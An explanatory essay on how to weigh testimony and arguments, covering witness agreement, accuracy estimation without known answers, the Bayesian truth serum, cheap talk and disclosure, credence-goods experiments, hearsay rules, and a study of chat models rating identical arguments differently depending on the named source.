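Agreement should also change your opinion of the witnesses. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, tested whether it does. They asked 100 people to imagine economists predicting that the British stock market would crash within six months, which the participants had thought unlikely. When one economist said he was certain of it, the participants considered a crash more likely but trusted him less. Their trust in him rose after two more economists agreed,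 although he had said nothing further.

The participants then learned that all three economists had studied at the same school and used the same models. When the school had a bad reputation, participants' belief in the crash and trust in the economists fell sharply. In a second experiment, people also took account of a shared school without being told whether it was good or bad. The results support the direction of the model's predictions but do not show that people adjust by the right amount.

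### Estimating accuracy without knowing the answers

Agreement between people can show how accurate they are, even when nobody knows any of the answers. Suppose three doctors, A, B and C, examine the same large set of X-rays and say whether each one shows a fracture. Assume that their mistakes are independent, and that each doctor is equally likely to be wrong whether or not there is a fracture.

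Let A be right with probability p and B with probability q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives a simple product:

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Each bracket measures how far a doctor is from guessing. It is 0 for a doctor who is right half the time and 1 for a doctor who is always right.

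Suppose A and B agree on 74% of the X-rays, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the third gives the square of A's value, 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. A's value is therefore 0.8, which makes B's 0.6 and C's 0.4. Converted back, these values mean that A is right 90% of the time, B 80% and C 70%.

Two doctors' agreement rate would not be enough to work out how often each is right. A rate of 74% fits one doctor who is right 90% of the time and another who is right 80%, but it also fits one who is always right and another who is right 74% of the time. Even with three doctors, you have to assume that they do better than chance, because doctors who were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree as often as doctors who were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time.

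The method also needs many X-rays. With only 100, B and C might easily agree on 58 instead of 62 by chance, and the calculation would then put A's accuracy at 99%.

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more general method for cases where several doctors record different things about the same patient. It allows a doctor's rate of missing real fractures to differ from her rate of reporting fractures that aren't there. The method starts with a rough guess at the answers, such as the majority view. It then estimates each doctor's error rates by comparing her records with those guesses, uses the error rates to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the results barely change. If most of the doctors are usually wrong, it may settle on the wrong answers.

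Knowing how accurate each doctor is changes how you should count their votes. Suppose A sees a fracture and B and C do not. A majority vote goes against A. But A's report has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favor of a fracture, while B's and C's reports have ratios of 4 and about 2.3 against it, which multiply to about 9.3. If a fracture was as likely as not before the reports, its probability after them is still close to even.

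When the answers eventually become known, a novice need not assume that the experts' mistakes are independent. Herrmann (2022), in *Prediction with expert advice applied to the problem of prediction with expert advice*, recommends a family of machine learning methods in which the novice averages the experts' predictions, giving less weight to experts who have done badly. For example, if she halves an expert's weight for each mistake, someone who has made two mistakes counts eight times as much as someone who has made five.

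If a hearer combines the experts' predictions using suitable weights, her average loss over many predictions comes close to that of the best expert, even if the experts are trying to mislead her. But like any use of track records, this works only if she can find out how each prediction turned out.

### The Bayesian truth serum

The methods for estimating accuracy take people's answers as given. In 2004, Drazen Prelec, a behavioural scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a way to reward honest answers even when nobody can check them, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. People earn points if their answer is more common than people predicted, and further points if their own predictions are accurate.

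The method uses the fact that your own opinion is evidence about what other people think. Suppose a large audience has seen a film, and everyone starts out thinking it equally likely that 70% or 30% of the audience enjoyed it. If you enjoyed it, you should now think there is a 70% chance that most people did, and so predict that 58% enjoyed it. Someone who disliked it should predict 42%.

Suppose 70% did enjoy it. The average prediction will be about 53%, so "enjoyed" is surprisingly common and "disliked" is surprisingly rare. Prelec's score for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric average of its predicted shares. The score is about +0.28 for "enjoyed" and −0.43 for "disliked", and the two are reversed if only 30% enjoyed the film. Someone who enjoyed it can therefore expect a score of +0.07 for saying so and −0.22 for lying.

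Each person does best by answering honestly if everyone else is honest, many people take part, and they started with similar beliefs. People who agreed on a false answer beforehand could defeat the method.

Prelec and two colleagues later used the same idea to find right answers that most people get wrong. Ask a crowd whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and many will say yes because it is a large and famous city. Suppose 60% say yes, but people predicted on average that 75% would. The majority is wrong, since the capital is Harrisburg, but "no" is more popular than people expected, so the method picks it. This works because people who know the capital also know that others will get it wrong, while those who say Philadelphia expect most people to agree with them.

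### When everyone makes the same mistake

All the methods that don't use known answers fail if people share an error. Two witnesses who name the same passenger out of a hundred are much less convincing if both had seen his face in a newspaper story about thieves. If a whole profession sincerely believes something false, its members will give the false answer and predict that their colleagues will too. The truth serum gives them no reason to say anything else, and no surprisingly popular answer appears, because Prelec's method works only if some people know better.

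The effect on estimates of accuracy is worse, because a shared mistake looks like skill. Suppose doctors A and B learned from the same faulty textbook, which leads them both to the wrong answer on a fifth of the X-rays. On the rest they are each right 90% of the time, independently, so each is right 72% of the time overall. Doctor C never read the textbook and is right 90% of the time overall.

A and B agree on 85.6% of the X-rays, while C agrees with each of them on only 67.6%. A hearer who assumes that the three doctors' mistakes are independent will calculate that A and B are each right 92% of the time and C only 71%. This is almost exactly the wrong way round, and it leads her to trust the two doctors with the bad textbook over the one who could have corrected them.

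A fourth doctor can help, because four doctors form six pairs, which is more information than the hearer needs to estimate four levels of accuracy. She can therefore check whether the figures fit together. If the mistakes are independent, the product she gets from the agreement of A and B, multiplied by the product for C and D, should equal the product for A and C multiplied by the product for B and D. If D is as good as C and also never read the textbook, the first result is 0.46 and the second is only 0.12. The hearer then knows that something is wrong, though she still has to find out who learned from what. But if all four doctors had used the textbook, every pair would agree on 85.6% of the X-rays, the two results would be equal, and all four doctors would seem to be right 92% of the time.

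## Interests, penalties and the cost of lying

A seller, a suspect or a job applicant may benefit if the hearer believes something false, and asking several of them won't help if they all have the same reason to mislead. A hearer who cannot check a claim should therefore consider what the speaker would gain from being believed and what he would lose if caught lying.

### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call statements cheap talk if they do not in themselves change what anyone gains or loses. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that such statements can still be informative, and use a job applicant called Sally to show when. The company, Rayco, does best with an able person in its demanding job and a less able person in its easy one, but it does not know how able Sally is. Suppose she would be bored in the easy job if she is able, and overwhelmed in the demanding one if she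 is not. Then she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and nobody can easily monitor her work, she may want it whatever her ability. She will then say she is able in either case, so her answer has a likelihood ratio of 1.

Most speakers' interests only partly match the hearer's. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) works out how much a hearer can learn from such speakers. Suppose Sally's skill is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and Rayco matches the difficulty of her job to its best estimate of her skill. Harder jobs pay more, so she would like one exactly 10 points above her skill. She cannot credibly tell Rayco the exact number. If Rayco believed her, she would add 10. If it subtracted 10 to allow for this, she would add 20, and so on.

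A vaguer message can work. Suppose Sally tells Rayco only whether her skill is below or above 30, and Rayco gives her a job at the average of that range, which is 15 or 65. If her skill is 20, she wants a job at 30, which is closer to 15, so she truthfully says "below". If her skill is 40, she wants a job at 50, which is closer to 65, so she truthfully says "above". She would like to exaggerate a little, but the only exaggeration available is too big. The dividing line has to be at 30. If it were at 50, Rayco would offer jobs at 25 or 75, and if Sally's skill were 45, she would falsely say "above" to get the harder one.

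The further apart their interests are, the fewer different messages Rayco can believe:

| How much harder a job Sally wants | Most messages that remain credible |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 7 |
| 2 points | 5 |
| 5 points | 3 |
| 10 points | 2 |
| 25 points or more | 1 |

With only one message, she says the same thing whatever her skill, and Rayco learns nothing. When she wants 5 extra points, the three ranges run from 0 to about 13, from 13 to 47 and from 47 to 100, so Rayco learns much more from a modest claim than from an ambitious one.

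Economists relied on this theorem for decades before Kono and Kandori showed, in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (2021), that the published proof contained incorrect statements. They repaired the proof, and the theorem still holds.

The theory assumes that Rayco knows how much Sally wants to exaggerate, and that she lies whenever lying benefits her. Farrell and Rabin concede that real people seem to lie less, and question each other less, than the theory predicts. In the theory, a hearer can always treat talk as meaningless noise, which Farrell and Rabin find absurd when the speaker has no reason to lie. In their view, people start from what the words usually mean and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

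A penalty makes lying less attractive only if somebody might discover the lie. Suppose a man who cares only about money can gain £500 by lying, and one such lie in ten comes out. The penalty has to be more than £5,000 to stop him. If nobody can ever find out, no penalty is large enough, and the hearer has to hope that the speaker dislikes lying.

### What silence shows

A speaker can prove some claims if they are true. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* puts these at the opposite extreme from cheap talk, since the speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that such a speaker may end up revealing everything, even if he would prefer to keep quiet.

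Suppose ten people are selling boats worth £1,000, £2,000 and so on up to £10,000. Each has a surveyor's report that he can show or hide but cannot alter. Buyers know this, and pay what they expect a boat to be worth. If nobody shows a report, every boat sells for the average, £5,500. The owners of the five best boats can get more by showing theirs. Buyers then know that the boats without reports are the five worst, worth £3,000 on average, so the owners of the £4,000 and £5,000 boats show their reports too. The average for the remaining boats falls to £2,000, so the owner of the £3,000 boat shows his report, and then the owner of the £2,000 boat does the same. Only the worst boat is left, and buyers can infer that it is worth £1,000 because its owner hasn't shown a report.

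This stops early if proof is expensive. If showing a report costs £1,700, the owners of the six best boats still do it. The boats without reports are worth £2,500 on average, and the owner of the £4,000 boat would keep only £2,300 after paying for proof. He therefore keeps quiet, and buyers would be wrong to assume that his boat is the worst.

Disclosure also stops early if some sellers have no report to show. Suppose there are two boats of each value, and only one of each pair has a report. Owners with reports on boats worth £5,000 or more will show them, while the other four owners with reports will stay silent, as will the ten who have none. A silent seller's boat is then worth about £4,600 on average, and there is only a 29% chance that he is hiding a report, so his silence should lower a buyer's estimate of the boat's value, but not by much.

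The same reasoning applies when people may have good reasons to withhold evidence, as with the employer who would not show a rejected applicant the other candidates' test scores. Suppose the applicant thinks it 80% likely that he told the truth about the scores, and he would certainly refuse to show them if he had lied. If 80% of honest employers would also refuse, to protect the candidates' privacy, his refusal should lower her confidence only to 76%. If 10% would refuse, it should fall to 29%. She can find out which refusal rate is closer to the truth by asking how other employers respond to such requests.

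Silence reveals nothing if the speaker would keep quiet whatever the truth was. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing, but she will earn more if Rayco hires her as a manager before she reveals it, so she has the same reason to keep quiet whichever task it is. A consultant who won't explain how to fix your machine until you pay her may be in this position, and her refusal is not evidence that she doesn't know.

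A seller who does offer proof can still choose which proof to offer. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model has a lower total lifetime cost. The chart may be accurate, but suppose he could have compared the furnaces in ten ways, and a mediocre model has an even chance of winning each comparison. If the results are independent, that model will win at least one 99.9% of the time. The buyer should ask for a comparison of her own choosing, and treat the ones he leaves out as she would treat a seller's silence.

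*Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic 2022) shows that buyers are not always better off knowing a seller's motives. In Onuchic's model, a seller reveals facts about his goods partly to steer buyers towards the more profitable ones. If he also has to reveal his profits, he can no longer steer buyers, and he may stop revealing the other facts.

### Goods you cannot judge after buying them

In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term credence goods for things whose quality the buyer cannot fully judge even after buying them. You can tell whether your car runs after a repair, but not whether it needed the new parts. You can tell even less about some goods, such as organic food, which may look and taste the same as any other.

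A mechanic can cheat you by doing too much, by doing too little, or by charging for work he did not do. Doctors have similar opportunities. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) mentions a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This suggests surgeons operate less on people who can judge their advice, although doctors may also be healthier or more afraid of surgery.

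To test the possible remedies separately, Dulleck and colleagues had 936 students trade in groups of four sellers and four customers for 16 rounds. In each round a customer had a problem that was equally likely to be minor or serious, but did not know which. The cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and cured only minor problems, and the expensive one cost 6 and cured both. A cure was worth 10 points to the customer. Each seller announced a price for each treatment, the customers decided whether to buy, and the seller then learned what was wrong. Afterwards a customer could tell whether the treatment had worked, but not whether a cheaper one would have been enough.

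The researchers varied four conditions, which made 16 versions of the game. Liability meant that the seller had to cure the problem. Verifiability meant that he had to charge for the treatment he had actually supplied. In some versions customers could recognise sellers they had met before, and in some they could choose between all four sellers. Without recognition or choice, the results were as follows:

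| Rule in force | Customers who bought | Possible gains achieved | Serious problems given the cheap treatment | Cheap treatments billed as expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 18% | 53% | 88% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% | – |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | – | 75% |
| Both | 82% | 81% | – | – |

In economic theory, either rule should be enough on its own, but verifiability hardly helped, seemingly because of the prices sellers chose. A seller who charges 6 points for the cheap treatment and 10 for the expensive one earns 4 either way, so he gains nothing by lying about which one the customer needs. Sellers bound by verifiability were expected to choose such prices to win trust, but only about 4% did. The most common prices were 6 and 8, which earned sellers 4 points on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the expensive one. A customer who compared these profits instead of the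 prices would have seen that sellers gained by giving the cheap treatment to people who needed the expensive one. Equal profits did not guarantee good advice either, since the few sellers who had them still gave the expensive treatment to 40% of customers with minor problems.

When neither rule was in force, letting customers recognise sellers raised the share who bought to 63% and cut false billing to 62%, but sellers still gave the cheap treatment for 56% of serious problems. Competition lowered the average price paid from 7.1 points to 5.4 and attracted more customers, but it didn't make sellers significantly more honest. Customers ended up with fewer points on average than if they had never bought anything, but under liability, competition roughly doubled their earnings.

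Even with no rule to stop them from cheating, 27% of sellers gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds. This is encouraging for a hearer who has to rely on a seller's conscience, but she would need to know which sellers they were.

The software enforced liability perfectly, whereas real customers have to complain and perhaps go to court. Liability also worked only because customers could tell when a treatment had failed, and it did nothing to stop the false bills, which they could not detect. A shopper who buys tuna on the promise that no dolphins died cannot tell whether the promise was kept, so a law against false labels can protect her only if an inspector goes out with the boats.

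Later field experiments found similar cheating in real markets. In 2013 Kerschbamer and Sutter, with Loukas Balafoutas and Adrian Beck, reported on 348 taxi rides in Athens. Drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the city, and more often padded the bill for those who seemed to be foreigners. Kerschbamer, Sutter and Daniel Neururer took computers with a known fault to repair shops, which charged over 80% more on average if the customer mentioned that insurance would pay. Felix Gottschalk, Wanda Mimra and Christian Waibel sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 Swiss dentists, and more than a quarter recommended treatment.

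These researchers could catch the cheating because they already knew the right answer, which an ordinary customer does not. But a driver can reduce a garage's temptation to cheat by paying it only to diagnose the fault and telling it that another garage will do the repair, so that it gains nothing by finding more to fix.

### Admissions that cost the speaker something

Speakers sometimes say things they would rather the hearer did not believe. Suppose that 30% of people selling a house with a leaking roof admit it, and 60% claim the roof is sound. Among sellers whose roofs are sound, 95% say so and 0.1% say the roof leaks. "It's sound" then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6 in favor of a sound roof, while "it leaks" has a ratio of 300 in favor of a leak.

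A damaging admission is evidence of sincerity only if the speaker expects it to hurt him and gains nothing else by making it. A father, for example, may falsely confess to a crime to protect his son. Such an admission is weaker evidence of competence, since an honest house seller may blame the roof for a leak that comes from a pipe.

A dishonest speaker can imitate a damaging admission by making a minor one. A man selling a car might tell you that the radio is broken, which takes £50 off the price, so that you will believe him when he says the engine is sound, though it needs £2,000 of work. Similarly, a financial adviser might be honest about small sums until you bring him your savings. It helps to ask whether you would have found out about the radio anyway, and how much the seller loses by admitting the fault compared with what he gains if you believe the rest.

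*Williamson v. United States* (1994), a U.S. Supreme Court case, began when a deputy sheriff stopped Reginald Harris for weaving on the highway and found 19 kilograms of cocaine in his rental car. Harris told a federal agent that the drugs belonged to a man named Williamson and that Harris was to leave them by a dumpster that night. When the agent began to arrange a trap there, Harris admitted that he had made up the dumpster story. He then said that Williamson had been driving ahead of him in another car and had seen the police search. In both versions, Harris admitted carrying the drugs and said they belonged to Williamson.

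The suitcases were already open, so Harris lost little by admitting that he had carried them, and he could hope for a shorter sentence if he helped convict someone more important. The court observed that "one of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth". It concluded that a damaging admission is itself more credible, but is no evidence that the statements around it are reliable.

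That is right about Harris but too strong as a general rule. Suppose the nurse who told you your brother's last words also tells you that she gave him his painkillers late, and she could lose her job for it. You had no other way of finding out, and she gains nothing if you believe her about his words. People who volunteer such things are probably more honest than average, so her admission should slightly raise your confidence in the rest of her account, though it is no evidence that she heard him correctly.

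### Why courts restrict hearsay

Williamson's trial raised a further problem, because Harris refused to testify. The prosecution wanted the agent to repeat what Harris had said, which was hearsay. In American federal law, hearsay is a statement that someone made outside the current trial or hearing and that one side offers as evidence that the statement is true. Letters of complaint from customers are hearsay if a company uses them to prove that a dealer cheated people, but not if it uses them only to show that it had received complaints when it dropped him.

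The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013) reprints the official reasons for the hearsay rule. A witness may have perceived an event wrongly, remembered it badly or described it misleadingly. Courts try to reduce these dangers by making witnesses take an oath, appear in person and answer the other side's questions. The agent could do all this, but questioning him would test only whether he had repeated Harris accurately. Nobody could ask Harris what he had seen or what he hoped to gain.

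According to the notes, people have traditionally thought that a witness's manner offers valuable clues, but research on lie detection gives little reason to believe this. Cross-examination is easier to defend, because a lawyer can ask for details that someone can check and point out contradictions. Even so, the idea that it exposes errors is described in the notes as a "belief, or perhaps hope".

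A total ban on hearsay would exclude a great deal of good evidence, so there are many exceptions. Federal Rule of Evidence 804(b)(3) admits a statement by an unavailable speaker if it was so contrary to his interests that a reasonable person in his position would have made it only if he believed it. The interest can be in money, property, a legal claim or avoiding punishment. Older common law did not count the interest in avoiding punishment, partly because judges feared that defendants would present invented confessions by absent strangers. The modern rule therefore requires corroboration in criminal cases when a statement exposes the speaker to criminal liability. Since December 2024, the amended *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay* has also required judges to consider any other evidence that supports or undermines the statement, such as evidence that the person who confessed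 was near the crime.

In Williamson's case, the Supreme Court held that the exception covers only the individual remarks that damaged the speaker. Harris's admission that he knew about the cocaine would qualify, because it gave up his only possible defence. Much of what he said about Williamson did little to harm Harris. An innocent-sounding remark can also be damaging in context. For example, "Sam and I went to Joe's house" is against the speaker's interest if it links him to Sam and Joe's conspiracy. The court sent the case back so that judges could examine each remark. Four of the nine justices would have excluded everything Harris said, because they thought his admissions were too closely mixed with attempts to shift the blame.

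Another old exception covers what dying people say about the cause of their death. Its original justification was religious, while modern defenders point to the psychological pressure of the moment. A dying person has little to gain by lying but also no punishment to fear, and may still want to hurt an enemy or protect a friend. The congressional committee that reviewed the rule did not count such statements among the most reliable hearsay, and in criminal trials it limited them to homicide cases.

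The rules are more relaxed when the speaker is in court. Under the older version of one rule, if a witness contradicted her earlier statement, jurors could usually treat that statement only as a reason to doubt her, unless she had made it under oath at a formal proceeding. In April the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) adopted an amendment, effective 1 December 2026, that lets jurors treat the earlier statement as evidence of what happened. The committee that drafted it reasoned that, because the witness is in court, lawyers can question her under oath about both versions.

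Nobody can put a computer program under oath or cross-examine it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) discusses what could replace an explanation when a party wants to use output from a machine-learning system that nobody can fully explain. The party could show how the system was trained and present validation studies showing that it seldom makes mistakes. The court could then examine the system's track record, but only on the kinds of question whose answers the researchers already knew.

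## Separating an argument from the person who makes it

Most speakers give some reasons for a claim, short of a complete proof, and the hearer can check a few of them. If an accountant advises you to sell a flat, you can redo his sums, but you may have to take his word for the sale price of the flat next door. Once you have heard his reasons, how much should it still matter who he is?

In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (Read the Sequences), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that who makes an argument should matter very little if you can follow all of it. He imagines Arthur, who hears one surprising statement about rocks from Barry, a famous geologist, and another from Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record. Knowing only this, Arthur thinks Barry's statement is 90% likely to be true and Charles's 10%. After both present full technical cases that turn out to be equally good,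 and Arthur checks the references, Barry has at best a minor advantage.

Knowing people's credentials, however, does not make the quality of their arguments irrelevant. Suppose David gives Arthur a strong argument about physics and Ernie gives him a weak one, which Ernie says is the best he can do. If Arthur then learns that David and Ernie have the same credentials, he still has much more reason to believe David, whether both are physicists or neither is.

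Yudkowsky explains the difference using conditional independence. Two facts are conditionally independent if, once you know a third, learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. Suppose a sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and the pavement is slippery 90% of the time when the sprinkler is on and never otherwise. If you know only that it is night, the chance that the pavement is slippery is 9%. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90% whether or not you also know that it is night, so the sprinkler "screens off" the night.

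In his view, true claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and experts believe claims because of those arguments. An expert's belief is therefore evidence that a good argument exists, but it adds nothing if you already know how good the argument is:

P(true | argument, expert) = P(true | argument)

In an invented example, a claim is as likely to be true as false. Strong arguments exist for 80% of true claims of its kind and 10% of false ones. An expert believes 90% of the claims with strong arguments and 20% of the rest.

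| What the hearer knows | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| The expert believes it | 74% |
| The argument is strong | 89% |
| The argument is strong and the expert believes it | 89% |

Yudkowsky admits that authority never becomes completely irrelevant. An expert is more likely to know of any opposing evidence, and some steps may take thirty years of experience to judge. He would give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement of his own. But he also writes that "algebra trumps authority", and gives the example of a minor mistake he found in one of Jaynes's books.

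Who makes an argument matters more when the speaker has something to sell. You may understand every line of a furnace salesman's chart and still need to know that he chose it from ten possible comparisons.

### Premises that rest on someone's word

Yudkowsky's equation assumes you know how good the argument is, but you may not be able to judge that by reading it. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, use the example of a man who says a new drug is safe because fifty experiments found no side effects. In one version he read this in the journal *Science*, and in another he got it from a circular email.

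The reasoning is the same in both versions. Suppose you would be 95% sure that the drug was safe if the fifty experiments really found nothing, and 50% sure otherwise. If you are 98% sure that *Science* reported the experiments correctly, you should be 94% sure that the drug is safe. If you are only 20% sure that the email reported them correctly, you should be 59% sure. The source still matters because you don't know whether the premise is true.

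It wouldn't help much if the email claimed more, either. Even if it mentioned five thousand experiments, enough to make you certain if they were real, your confidence should rise only to 60%. Confidence levels off in the same way in Hahn and colleagues' model, where a partly reliable source can change a hearer's belief only so far, however strong the evidence it reports. In practice your confidence might even fall, since Collins and colleagues found that people trust a source less after it makes an unexpected claim. Looking up one of the experiments would help more.

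Hahn and colleagues asked 97 school students in South Wales how convinced a listener should be by arguments like these, on topics that included a genetically modified crop and whether a shop had a certain dress. The students gave higher ratings when the source was reliable and when there was more evidence. As the model predicts, the amount of evidence mattered more when the source was reliable, though this effect was much smaller than the other two.

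### Arguments the hearer cannot judge

A hearer can also misjudge an argument even when she has all of it. In the example with the expert, suppose she finds 80% of strong arguments convincing, but also 40% of weak ones. If an argument convinces her, its conclusion is only 62% likely to be true. If she then learns that the expert believes it too, the figure rises to 80%, assuming her mistakes are unrelated to his. His opinion matters again because she knows only how strong the argument seemed to her. If weak arguments convinced her as often as strong ones, she would learn nothing by reading them and should go by what the expert believes.

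The blogger Scott Alexander decided that he was in this position with ancient history. In Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, he recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory *Ages in Chaos* and finding it obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously correct, and so did the rebuttals to those. Reading other cranks helped him most. Each seemed to have practically proved his theory, but the theories contradicted each other. For example, Noah's Flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit.

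Anyone can try this test without knowing the right answer. If five incompatible theories all convince you, you have been wrongly convinced at least four times. Yudkowsky limits his rule to hearers who can understand the argument, but many of Velikovsky's readers presumably thought they could.

Alexander now accepts what professors of archaeology say. If someone offers him a good argument that they are wrong about the early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind. His reason is that false arguments in this field convince him as easily as true ones, so by Bayes' rule, finding an argument convincing shouldn't change his beliefs. He does this only in fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. He thinks doctors are similarly right to ignore exciting new studies until other researchers have repeated them and pooled the results.

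The drawback is that nobody can argue such a person out of a mistake. Alexander notes that "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird to people who grew up in some circles, so the same policy would keep them believing in astrology. He also grants that only people without this defence can discover that something basic is wrong, although they are more likely to end up believing Velikovsky. The policy may therefore suit most people, but if everyone followed it, a society would never correct its most basic errors.

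Alexander goes too far when he says he won't admit even the slightest possibility that the other person is right. An argument he cannot judge should leave his confidence unchanged, and for a fringe theory his confidence might be 1%, not zero. He could also pass the argument to someone who can judge it. If a specialist finds 90% of correct theories convincing and only 5% of incorrect ones, her approval should raise his confidence from 1% to about 15%.

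In *The Role of Trust in Argumentation*, Dutilh Novaes (2020) points out that people often dismiss arguments against their firmest beliefs by discrediting the source. She concludes that arguments cannot make up for a lack of trust, because people are wary of arguing with someone they distrust. That seems true of many real disputes, but people who refuse to listen can miss good arguments. Arthur would have missed one as good as Barry's if he had stopped listening when he heard about Charles's arrests. Still, nobody has time to hear everyone out, so it is reasonable to use reputation to decide whose arguments to read, as mathematicians did with Mochizuki.

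### Keeping three judgements apart

Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, proposes rules for when AI systems should consider who is speaking, and the rules would suit people just as well. Loi thinks it is right to ignore the source when you can verify a claim by inspection, as with a proof. But AI systems mostly deal with testimony, and ignoring its source discards evidence about the speaker's expertise, motives and reasons for speaking.

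Loi therefore rejects what he calls the Platonic approach, which ignores sources by default. A more sophisticated version could include rules about when sources matter, but he doubts anyone could write them all in advance. For example, disagreeing with one's own side has much worse consequences in some institutions than in others. He prefers a "Liberal" approach, in which a system has to explain how it weighed a source so that others can challenge that judgment.

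Many claims are partly checkable. Loi's rule for these is to judge the logic and mathematics without regard to the speaker, and to consider the speaker only for the parts that rest on testimony. The evaluator should also say openly which parts it treated in which way. Throughout, it should keep three questions separate:

- How good are the argument's reasoning and evidence?
- How credible is the supposed source on this subject?
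- How likely is it that the source really said this?

Readers can easily overlook whether an argument really came from its named source. Suppose a leaflet bearing the name of an anti-war group calls for more military research. You might suspect a forgery, or, if the leaflet is genuine, give it extra credit because it is testimony against interest. But the quality of the leaflet's reasoning is the same in either case.

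Loi became concerned about this when he examined how two chat models rated political arguments. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 4 rated an argument for loosening Germany's limit on government borrowing 0.65 out of 1 with no name attached and 0.75 under the name of Christian Lindner. Its stated reason was that a fiscal conservative would change his mind only if the economic problems were severe. In another conversation, it lowered its rating of an argument for keeping the limit from 0.65 to 0.60 under the name of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, because the argument did not fit her party's traditional position. The model counted an unexpected position in favour of one argument and against the other, and gave no rule for telling the cases apart.

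This was weak evidence, because in nearly every run all the names appeared in a single conversation, where earlier ratings could affect later ones. In his October 2026 revision, Loi withdrew several conclusions he had drawn from these conversations, including a claim that the models penalised one political side more than the other.

### The same text under different names

Loi then ran a preregistered study, which means that he recorded his plan publicly before collecting the data. He used six fixed texts, two on opposite sides of each of three debates, about American AI policy, German borrowing and Swiss nuclear power. He put different names on them and asked for each rating in a separate request. This produced 2,976 usable ratings from five chat models and one automated evaluator. The clearest result came from GPT-6 Sol, which gave two of the texts these average ratings:

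| Argument | Under CODEPINK, an anti-war group | Under College Republicans, a student group |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 |

The effect of the name must have depended on what the text said, because changing the name shifted the national-security argument's score by 0.28 and the civil-rights argument's by only 0.02, in the opposite direction. If the model had simply preferred College Republicans, that name would have raised both scores by about the same amount, and if one text had simply been better, it would have scored higher by a similar amount under both names.

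It is less clear why the ratings differed. Loi did not ask for ratings without a name, so he cannot tell whether CODEPINK's name lowered the rating or College Republicans' raised it. Besides their politics, the groups may also differ in how familiar and expert they seem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated two groups from the same side of the German debate differently, so the models cannot simply have been marking down everyone who departed from their own side. GPT-4o showed only small effects, but that does not prove that it ignores sources.

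Rating an argument differently under different names is not always a mistake, since a group's credibility should matter if its argument relies on facts that only the group can vouch for. But a written evaluation of the CODEPINK version questioned whether the group had made the argument at all, which is a reason to doubt the attribution but not the reasoning. A model's written explanation of a rating may not reflect what produced the rating, however.

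### A correct sum from unpublished records

Suppose a neurologist writes in an article that a diet cut her patients' migraines by a quarter. Her 20 patients averaged 4.80 migraines in the month before the diet and 3.60 in the month after. She has not published their records.

The fall of 1.20 is a quarter of 4.80 whoever wrote the article, and you can check this yourself. You can also check whether the averages are possible. Each patient had a whole number of migraines, so an average over 20 patients must be a multiple of 0.05, as both of these are. An average of 3.63 would have shown that something was wrong. Someone who picked two averages at random, to two decimal places, would pass this check only one time in 25, but someone who invented migraine counts for 20 patients and averaged them would always pass.

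You can see the gap in the argument without knowing anything about its author. People often seek help when their migraines are unusually frequent, so many of them would have had fewer the next month without any diet. The neurologist's reputation does not close the gap. She could help close it by telling you how much such patients usually improve on their own, but then you would be relying on her word for another premise.

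You also have to rely on her word for the migraine counts, so it matters whether she keeps careful records and whether she earns money from the diet. If you learn that she earns money from it, you should be less sure of the records but no less sure of the division.

Finally, she may not have written the article, which you found on the website of a company that sells the diet. Say you think it 80% likely that she did. If you would be 95% sure of the figures if they were hers, and 30% sure if the company had just put her name on the article, you should be 82% sure of them overall. If you ring her hospital and find out whether she wrote it, your confidence in the figures will rise to 95% or fall to 30%, but the argument will still have the same gap.

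Under Loi's rule, if you pass the claim on, you would say that you checked the arithmetic, that you are taking the neurologist's word for the figures, and that the figures do not show the diet worked. A friend who knows her can then correct you about the records without redoing the arithmetic.
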